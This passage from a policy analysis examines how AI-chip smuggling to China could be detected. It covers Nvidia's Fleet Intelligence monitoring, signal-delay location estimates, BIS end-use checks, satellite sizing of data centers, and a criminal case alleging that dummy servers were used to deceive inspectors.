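Even so, the checks seem to have missed some smuggling. According to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, five people involved in smuggling Nvidia chips told The Information that Super Micro's recent inspections had not caught them. Super Micro told Reuters that it follows all US export requirements.

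Smugglers' accounts to a journalist are poor evidence of how well the inspections worked overall, because anyone the inspectors had caught would have been less likely to talk. The accounts also omit Dell's results and don't say how many customers the companies visited or how many servers they could not find. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether the inspections failed often or rarely. The accounts do show that a clean report from a server maker does not prove that a customer still has its chips.

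Super Micro and Dell also had a conflict of interest. Fortune noted that both were already under scrutiny for their possible role in the flow of chips to China, so a missing server could draw attention to their own sales practices as well as lose them a customer. An outside inspector would not have that conflict, but would need the company's records to know what to look for.

### Fleet Intelligence

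Software can check a server's location every day, while a visit shows only where it is that day. Nvidia now offers such software for free as Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-center GPUs. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as an "opt-in" service that customers would install themselves.

In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require Southeast Asian companies to enroll in its previously optional Fleet Intelligence tool if they wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.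 Nvidia did not specify in the announcement when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to an operator that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

To use the service, an operator installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent collects telemetry, the data a running machine sends about its own state. For each GPU, it reads the power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, and how busy the chip is. It also reads the server's processor, disk and network activity, according to Nvidia's documentation for the code (2026). The code is public, so operators and governments can check what the agent collects.

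The agent can read these values but cannot change anything on the machine, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip that turned up in China. Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there, though, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out. None of the listed readings identifies the customer, so a GPU that runs at full power all night might be training a hospital's image classifier or a Chinese laboratory's language model.

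The service uses attestation, a cryptographic check, to confirm that a GPU is genuine. The agent obtains measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with a certificate on the device that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it.

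Nvidia said when it released the service in May 2026 that attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 and H200 are older Hopper chips, so the service can monitor them but cannot confirm their identity through attestation. The chips behind the Commerce Department's 2024 request were almost certainly Hopper chips or older ones. Company-run attestation will therefore be more useful for protecting chips sold in the future than for finding those that have already gone missing.

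### Estimating location from signal delay

Nvidia's service estimates a chip's location partly from how long its messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). An Nvidia official compared the service's accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia combines this delay with other technical measurements.

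The method works because light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, and no message through the fiber can go faster. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal took about 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip can be at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delay.

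Suppose the server is in Singapore. The area within 1,000 km of it includes peninsular Malaysia and Jakarta, but not mainland China or the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. A single measurement could therefore show that a chip was not in China, but not which Southeast Asian country it was in. A second server would narrow the area. If one in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 200 km of the city, which rules out Singapore, about 300 km away.

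This narrowing reaches about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate reported by Voltgrid News. The center is a research group at Georgetown University. Light covers 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small, ordinary network delays are enough to blur the estimate. Two data centers on opposite sides of the narrow strait between Malaysia and Singapore could look the same. That matters little to an official worried about China, but more to one who has licensed a shipment to a particular building.

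The greater problem for the November 2026 rule is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A Malaysian operator could rent a thousand H100s, well above the licensing threshold, to a company headquartered in China, and every chip would correctly show up in Malaysia.

Nvidia may be separately collecting information about who uses its chips. It now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment. It has commercial reasons to ask, since demand exceeds supply. If the report is right, Nvidia's lists will be broader than the information BIS gets from license applicants, who have to name only the remote users linked to a few listed places. The report doesn't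 suggest that Nvidia would share the lists with a government.

### Who holds the data

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. It has not published a total for comparison, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Even if each GPU brought in $100,000, a deliberately high figure that includes networking equipment, the $107.6 billion of data-center revenue in Nvidia's October quarter would correspond to more than a million GPUs. The tool therefore covers the equivalent of at most a tenth of one quarter's sales.

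The early users, which included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, also chose to join. Operators that volunteer for monitoring are unlikely to be the ones that worry investigators most. The new requirement should correct some of this bias, but as announced it applies only to foreign neoclouds. It leaves out the hyperscalers, American neoclouds and companies that buy chips for their own use.

The agent sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and the operator views them on a dashboard. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. US export rules require exporters to keep transaction records for five years, and smuggling investigations can easily take more than a year.

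Nvidia has not announced any direct feed to a government. It presents the tool as a way to verify the identity and location of its products for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe how an operator can request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The operator could give this report to an auditor, who could use the signature to detect any later changes. The auditor would still have to find out whether the operator owned other machines. Voltgrid News noted that it is still unclear whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

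BIS might be able to demand the data from Nvidia anyway under its power over exporters' records, although it is unclear whether this power covers daily telemetry from a server in Malaysia. Company-run checks create records that might not otherwise exist, and a later law or subpoena could require the company to hand them over. This is perhaps the best reason for a government to welcome the checks even if it doubts the company's motives.

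American calls for location verification led China's top cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, Free Malaysia Today reported. Nvidia has strongly denied that there are any. Publishing the code and letting customers install the software themselves partly answers the suspicion of backdoors. But that answer would become less convincing the more routinely Nvidia's data reached BIS, and some foreign customers might look for another supplier.

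### How firmly a promise binds

Leading AI companies have also made voluntary promises to the US government about safety in general. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of such commitments, on September 29, 2026. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, six companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these measures requires companies to share data about chips or computing use, although the standards could still add such a requirement.

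The main objection to relying on such promises is that a company can narrow or withdraw what it gives voluntarily. Nvidia made an optional service mandatory by announcing the change, and it could reverse the change the same way. It could also exempt a large customer or drop the location estimate without asking any official. In 2021 the Commerce Department let companies report types of customer instead of names. It then did not disclose which companies had answered poorly, so none of them faced public consequences.

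Supporters reply that companies keep their word to protect their reputations and avoid regulation. The record supports the point about regulation. In 2021 many companies refused to share data for months, and the pledges came after Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds two weeks after BIS released its rule and three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee. Congress was negotiating over the Chip Security Act at the time. Nvidia's customers respond to similar pressure. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs.

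Reputation is a weaker restraint, because a company's reputation suffers only from breaches that outsiders can see. A government that relies on voluntary sharing therefore needs to keep the power to compel it, and companies need to believe the government would use that power. Nvidia has asked Congress to put the remote-access rules into a statute, according to Martin. Unlike a promise by Nvidia, a statute would also bind its competitors.

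## The case for governments gathering the information themselves

A law can force a company to report, but officials still need a way to check whether the report is true. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, American regulators had relied largely on carmakers' own laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software recognized the test and turned up the pollution controls. In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University tested the cars on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen already had a legal duty to be honest, but regulators caught it only because of these independent measurements.

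People who want governments to gather their own information about AI chips argue that chipmakers have the same conflict of interest as the server makers that checked their own customers. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how senators asked Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 how, and in what numbers, the company's chips may have reached China. Because of the conflict of interest, a chipmaker's figures for missing chips are more likely to be too low than too high, and an official with no second measurement cannot tell by how much. Even occasional independent checks would help, because a company that might be caught has a reason to report accurately on all its chips, including those that nobody inspects.

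Inspectors need to check only a fairly small number of servers. Suppose an operator received 1,000 servers and secretly sold 50 of them. An inspector who picks servers at random from the delivery list has a 5 percent chance of picking a missing one each time. After 45 picks, the chance of having picked no missing servers is 0.95^45, or about 10 percent, so the inspector has about a 90 percent chance of catching the operator. This works only if the delivery list, which comes from the seller, is complete. Officials still depend on company records to know what was delivered, but they can check for themselves where the servers are now.

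### Visits by officials

BIS already makes such visits in its end-use checks. A specialist searches shipping and license records for a risky transaction, asks the exporter for documents such as the invoice, and notifies the foreign government or company that a visit is coming. An officer then goes to the site and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the item as the rules allow, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or could not be found.

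The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how well this worked for exports linked to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 676 checks, officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. In its reply, BIS cited the almost 20 percent rated unfavorable or unverified as evidence that the checks were effective. But fewer than 6 percent turned up signs of a violation. In the other 14 percent, BIS could not tell whether there had been one. Even an unverified result can be useful, as when BIS found that a buyer had no premises at the Hong Kong address it had given, which the exporter's paperwork would probably not have shown.

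An officer on site can match a server to its serial number, which isn't possible with satellite images or customs forms. But the operator often knows the date of the visit in advance, and the officer can't see who is using the servers over the internet.

### Customs records, tenders, informants and intelligence

BIS uses customs data to choose many of its targets. These are government records, but exporters fill in the declarations, and a single customs code can cover both a rack of AI chips and an ordinary office server. Officials can learn more by comparing two countries' records. If Taiwan records far more servers leaving for Malaysia than Malaysia records arriving, some of them may have gone elsewhere. Differences in timing and valuation can produce the same gap, so investigators can treat a mismatch as a lead but not as proof.

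The auditors found that BIS was poorly equipped for this kind of work. Its specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked the risky ones in spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack." One specialist checked the previous 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years.

Procurement documents can be more precise, because a tender often names the buyer and the exact chip. In January 2024, Reuters used public tenders to show that Chinese universities, state research institutes and military bodies had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. However, private companies rarely publish tenders, and a tender shows only that someone wanted to buy. Buyers can also stop naming the chip after seeing their purchases in the news.

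Employees of a smuggler, a server maker or a data center may know who really rents the machines and what their managers knew about it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, proposed paying informants a share of the fines resulting from their tips. Rewards would probably bring in more tips, but a government can't work out from tips how many chips are missing overall, and some tips will come from people with a grudge.

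Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources inside smuggling networks, and they may be the only way to learn what Chinese laboratories run on their own chips. Officials often can't use the results in court, or show them to a company, without exposing the source. Even within BIS, new specialists could not search some export systems because they lacked the clearance. Outsiders can't judge how much the agencies know. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the country's AI computing power from the outside, expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own. It also argues that officials need to get more information from companies, through a know-your-customer scheme or something similar, to learn how China uses its computing power.

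### How Epoch AI sizes a data center

Anyone with a modest budget can buy satellite images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centers to companies, while Epoch AI publishes its methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database is detailed enough for a reader to follow the process from the first photograph to the number of chips.

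The researchers first have to find the site. They start with news reports, company announcements and social media posts, then search images of the area for a building with cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for newly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

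The next step is to count the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat gives a good idea of how much power the chips draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates capacity from features such as the number and diameter of the fans. Google has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at one building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

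The chips and other computing equipment draw somewhat less than that, because lighting and power supplies also produce heat. Epoch AI assumes that a Google facility's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment. The cooling capacity should lie between those two figures, so the computing equipment in Omaha can draw about 175 to 210 megawatts.

The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74. If a site has 100 megawatts of computing equipment and its chips are rated at 1,000 watts, each chip needs 1,740 watts and the site holds about 57,000 chips.

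Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the imaginary site, that means between 71 and 140 megawatts, or between about 41,000 and 80,000 chips. A wrong guess about which chip the site uses would widen the range further. The cooling model can also be badly wrong when someone misidentifies the equipment. It once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

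Company statements enter the calculation at several points, mostly after the fans have been counted:

| What Epoch AI needs to know | Main evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and construction dates | Satellite images, news, permits | Mostly outsiders |
| Cooling capacity | Fans counted in images, product specifications | Image suppliers and cooling manufacturers |
| Backup power | Air-quality permits | The data-center company, for a local regulator |
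| Type of chip | Estimates of which chips the owner has bought | Partly chipmakers, through revenue figures and comments to investors |
| Power and speed of each chip | Data sheets | Chipmakers |

The permits are more trustworthy than their reliance on companies' own statements might suggest. A company applying to run diesel generators has to tell the local regulator how many it will install, and has little reason to think about export controls at that point. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources or estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

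The type of chip is harder to check independently. Satellite images don't show it, so unless the company has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from its separate estimates of chip sales and ownership. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported revenue, splits it among chip generations using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by chip prices from the press and analysts. This gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold through October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed. An error of that size matters little when comparing countries, but it amounts to about 460,000 chips, so nobody could use the estimate to find a smuggled shipment. Comparing the two sales figures is also a weak test of Nvidia's honesty, because both come originally from Nvidia.

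As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data-center database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and many of the sites it misses are probably smaller than 100 megawatts. About one megawatt of chips triggers BIS's November 2026 rule, and an operator could go well over that without any visible change to the building. Epoch AI also often can't tell who is renting a site's chips.

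Satellite images are most useful where officials cannot visit and companies disclose little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. American inspectors are unlikely to count those chips in person. Even this estimate relies partly on company disclosures, but Huawei cannot easily hide the size of its cooling plant from satellites.

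Electricity data could fill some of the gaps. Developers usually have to apply for a grid connection well before a site opens, and once it is running, the utility's meter shows how much power it uses. A government with access to the meter data could distinguish a busy data center from a half-empty one, which is difficult from a photograph. It would still be relying on companies, but utilities have much less at stake in chip sales than Nvidia or the data center's operator. Meter data is less informative where a site runs its own gas turbines, and it doesn't show whose work the chips are doing.

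### The Oxford census of cloud regions

A cheaper way to find AI chips is to look at what cloud companies offer for rent. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins did this in *Compute North vs. Compute South* for six hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each company divides its service into cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centers named after a nearby city, and customers choose the region where their work will run. In October 2023, the researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to record which of five Nvidia chips each region offered.

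They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent at least one of the chips in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, but the American ones had newer hardware. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip on the list: eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

The census shows where customers could rent a type of chip, but not how many chips were there. A region with 50 H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. The researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from hyperscalers, but none would or could give them chip counts, which the companies treat as highly confidential. The census also leaves out custom chips such as Google's.

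Smuggled chips are unlikely to appear in such a census. One interviewee thought that any restricted chips reaching China probably went into private clusters, because a public cloud company that advertised them would risk its business with Nvidia. The results also go out of date quickly. In October 2023, Malaysia had only one region with AI chips, and all of those chips were V100s, a model from 2017. The country has since become one of the main destinations for data-center investment in Asia. A government could repeat the census every few months at little cost, but it would still depend on the companies' own catalogs for the information.

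### Is BIS short of staff or short of access?

BIS's enforcement unit had a budget of $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials posted overseas in fiscal 2026 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Nearly all took place after the goods had shipped, and officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent. The total was just over 1,400 a year earlier, according to a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill also puts the number of export control officers abroad at only 11 as of 2025. If those 11 made all the checks credited to officers abroad,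 each made about 147 in a year, or nearly three a week. The checks covered every kind of export that BIS controls, so AI chips were only part of the work. The bureau has since added posts, although Kessler's figure of 25 may include other jobs.

The inspector general's office calculated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. BIS objected, fairly, that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. License applications are a better comparison. BIS processed about 30,500 in 2025, roughly 17 for every end-use check, though it also checks goods that shipped without a license.

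The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal 2027, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of that, $301 million and 669 positions would go to enforcement, with 65 officials overseas. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million, nearly double the 2026 amount. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to support the increase.

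A staff shortage is clearly part of the problem, but BIS has not worked out how many people it needs. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, but BIS refused, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. Some of the backlog comes from poor software, which hiring more inspectors would not fix.

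BIS also told the auditors that officers' access to sites is one of the limits on its checks, and the 94 unverified results include buyers that would not cooperate. In October 2022 the bureau announced that it would put companies on a restricted list if their government held up a check for 60 days. That gives foreign governments a reason to cooperate, but BIS still needs their permission to carry out checks.

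Other critics think BIS's leaders already have evidence and fail to act on it. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports such allegations from former Commerce Department officials. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the department, accused it of failing to enforce its own controls, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Former employees and opposition politicians may have reasons to exaggerate, but if they are right, hiring 370 more people for enforcement would achieve less than Kessler hopes.

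The claim that BIS mainly lacks staff is therefore more convincing for some questions than for others. With more officers and better software, BIS could locate many more chips, but it would learn much less about who uses them, because that information is in the operators' customer records.

### Governments that host foreign companies' data centers

The United States can at least question Nvidia and Amazon under its own law. Most governments have no major chipmaker or large cloud company based in their country. But they have authority over the data centers on their territory, so they can require building permits, send inspectors and read the electricity meters.

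*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information to cover 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of the value was 56 percent. Domestic operators accounted for 11 percent of the total value across all projects. The figures are rough, partly because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

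If a data center's operator is American, the US government may be able to demand its records even when the servers are in Johor or São Paulo. It could then know more about the data center than the host country's government does. Singapore faced a similar problem in 2025, when it had to ask the United States for help investigating servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

To see more of what passed through its ports, Malaysia began requiring permits on July 14, 2025, for exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. The chips were not yet on its list of strategic goods, so the trade ministry used a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The clause requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that they know or reasonably suspect will be misused.

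The rule gave Malaysia its own source of information about chips leaving the country, and a legal basis for stopping them. However, it depends on exporters to report their shipments, and a smuggler can describe the servers as something else. It also doesn't cover chips that stay in a Malaysian data center and serve customers in China, the practice BIS targeted in November 2026. The law Malaysia is now considering on data centers and their use of advanced chips could cover that practice if it requires operators to tell the government who their customers are.

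## How much chipmakers and cloud providers actually know

A Malaysian law requiring data-center operators to name their customers would inform the government only if the operators knew who their customers were. Every proposal for learning more about AI chips has the same limit. Supporters of mandatory reporting assume that companies have useful information, and supporters of voluntary sharing assume that companies know more than officials could find out alone. People who want independent checks often suspect that companies know more than they admit.

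No company follows a chip through its whole life, and each often learns much less in the ordinary course of business than it could with some effort. Many companies both run data centers and rent out chips, but they learn different things from each job.

| Who | Sees in ordinary business | Could see by looking | Cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Orders from direct customers, some details of the buyers behind them | Serial numbers of chips under repair, data from its monitoring software, customer lists it demands from buyers | Resales, and who uses a chip over the internet |
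| Server maker | Serial numbers, delivery addresses, the final user named in the order | Whether delivered servers are installed and running | Where a server goes after an inspection, and what its own staff conceal |
| Distributor | The buyer, the price, the delivery address | The buyer's owners, and whether it has a data center | The buyer's later sales, and whether the chips are in use |
| Data-center operator | Tenants, racks in the building, power draw | Serial numbers, volume of network traffic | Tenants' own customers, and the content of their work |
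| Cloud provider | Account holders, chips rented, hours used, often power and network use | How hard each chip is working, who owns an account holder | Customers' code and data, and people hiding behind a reseller |
| Regulator | License applications, export declarations, required reports | Records it can demand, sites it can visit, intelligence | Sales that need no license, and most use of chips abroad |

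A distributor is often the only company in the chain that deals directly with a small buyer, so it has a good chance of spotting a front company. If a new firm orders 200 eight-chip servers, the distributor could ask where the firm will install them, because they would draw about two megawatts, far more than an ordinary office can supply. A firm without a convincing answer probably plans to resell them. But the distributor earns its money from the sale and usually doesn't help run the servers, so it has little reason to ask and hears little afterwards. If it sold to another distributor, it may never learn the final buyer's name.

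### Nvidia's view of its own supply chain

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a long and complicated supply chain, adding, "Along the path, there are sources of leakages" (Free Press Journal, *'Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips'*, 2026). In his written testimony, he called smuggling too complex for any one company to stop (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

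That is a fair description of the chain, but a company that can't stop smuggling may still know which customers look suspicious.

Nvidia's sales records were good enough for it to identify and block Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under US criminal investigation. In June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for those records, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list and stopped all sales and shipments to it, a spokesperson told the Financial Times (quoted in Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

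Huang seemed to know much less. Two House committees interviewed him for 11 hours on December 1. According to the Republican majority's summary, which Gioino reports, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Two days later he told senators that Nvidia had stopped because it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers and got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

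A chief executive may well not remember one customer's sales figures, and Huang may have asked his staff between the two hearings. Still, complexity explains little here. Nvidia's staff had traced the chips to particular buildings and were standing in front of the boxes, but they lacked the customer's cooperation. Huang maintains that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

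Repairs are another source of information, because GPUs fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 would have about 600 such faults a year. Many faults don't require a new part, but a customer that claims a replacement under warranty normally has to give the serial number and a delivery address. A supplier should therefore wonder why a buyer of thousands of GPUs never asks for a repair. Server makers handle many of these claims, so Nvidia would need their records as well as its own. Owners of smuggled chips can stay out of these records by using independent repair shops, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen firms in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips.

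Software can reveal more than sales or repair records, but only about machines whose operators run it. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, covers a small share of the GPUs the company has sold. Once enrollment is compulsory for foreign neoclouds, Nvidia could compare the serial numbers shipped to each one with those that report to the service. Nvidia could not tell from a missing report whether a chip was in a warehouse waiting for power or had been diverted to a data center in Shenzhen, but it would know which customer to ask.

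### The dummy servers

A server maker knows more than Nvidia about where its machines went, but a criminal case shows how that knowledge can be unreliable. On March 19, 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men connected to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme without naming the company. Super Micro confirmed its link to the three and stressed that it is not a defendant, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

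Prosecutors allege that the men directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from American assembly lines to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. At least $510 million worth were shipped to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

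Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Much of the account has not yet been tested in court.

If prosecutors are right, the first failure was inside Super Micro. A board member knew where the servers were going, but the compliance team, whose job was to find out, received false documents that named Company-1 as the final user. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said the individuals had deceived the company too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A legal duty to report final users would not have helped much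 here, because the compliance team would have named Company-1 to the government in good faith.

Super Micro sent people to check the servers in August 2025, but before the audit the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummies, non-working copies of machines that were already in China. They staged thousands of dummies in all. Some were later kept in a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing these by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but don't give its result.

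Checking serial numbers won't reveal missing servers if each dummy carries the right sticker, even when an inspector picks servers at random from a delivery list. To catch the fraud, the inspector has to open the machines or switch some of them on. Keeping the servers in a warehouse was itself suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and a buyer wastes money by storing them. Super Micro's total revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $22 billion, so Company-1 was a large enough customer for someone to ask why its machines weren't running.

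Nvidia was one step further from the alleged smuggling, and did not immediately answer when Reuters reporters Singh, Freifeld and Nellis asked whether it had known about it. Its ordinary records would show chips going to Super Micro, a legitimate and very large customer, and perhaps an estimate of Company-1's share. But Nvidia had some warning, because Reuters had reported in 2024 that Chinese buyers were getting banned Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro and others.

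*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the case as evidence against relying on industry. That reading is reasonable, since a compliance team will struggle to investigate its own company's co-founder. But the same dummies were in place for the government's inspectors, who had no obvious advantage in spotting them. The most damaging evidence that prosecutors have described is camera footage and encrypted messages, which investigators can get with a warrant or an informant. Neither a company's routine reports nor an ordinary site visit would have produced it.

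### What the law counts as knowledge

A seller can classify an AI chip on its own, but to work out whether a sale needs a license, it relies largely on what the buyer says about the chip's destination, user and use. Applying US export law when a buyer has lied therefore requires determining what the seller knew.

A company that ships a restricted chip straight to China without a license can face a civil penalty even if it did not know it needed one. But if it sells the chip to a buyer in Malaysia who later sends it on to China, it has usually broken the rules only if it knew this would happen or helped bring it about. Being aware that this was highly probable counts as knowing.

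Courts call deliberate avoidance of the facts willful blindness. Under the test the US Supreme Court described in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, defendants are willfully blind if they believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A sales manager who suspects that a customer is a front and tells the staff to stop asking about it would probably meet this test, but a careless seller who never suspected anything would not.

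BIS gives companies more practical advice in a list of red flags, or signs that a buyer may not be what it seems. A customer may be vague about how it will use the goods, order products that don't suit its business, or turn down installation and maintenance that buyers normally want. A seller that sees a red flag has to look into it. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the guidance in a June letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). If the seller cannot explain the red flag and goes ahead anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of the violation. BIS may also treat deliberately ignoring red flags as a reason for a heavier penalty.

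Under the same guidance, exporters have long had no duty to check what a customer tells them unless there are red flags or a specific rule requires it. This gives sellers some reason not to investigate. Suppose a server maker has ten new customers and thinks each has a 10 percent chance of being a front for a Chinese buyer. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is a front is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The server maker can be fairly confident that some of its machines will end up in China, but the probability is not high for any one customer. The law doesn't define "high probability" as a percentage, but 10 percent is very unlikely to be enough.

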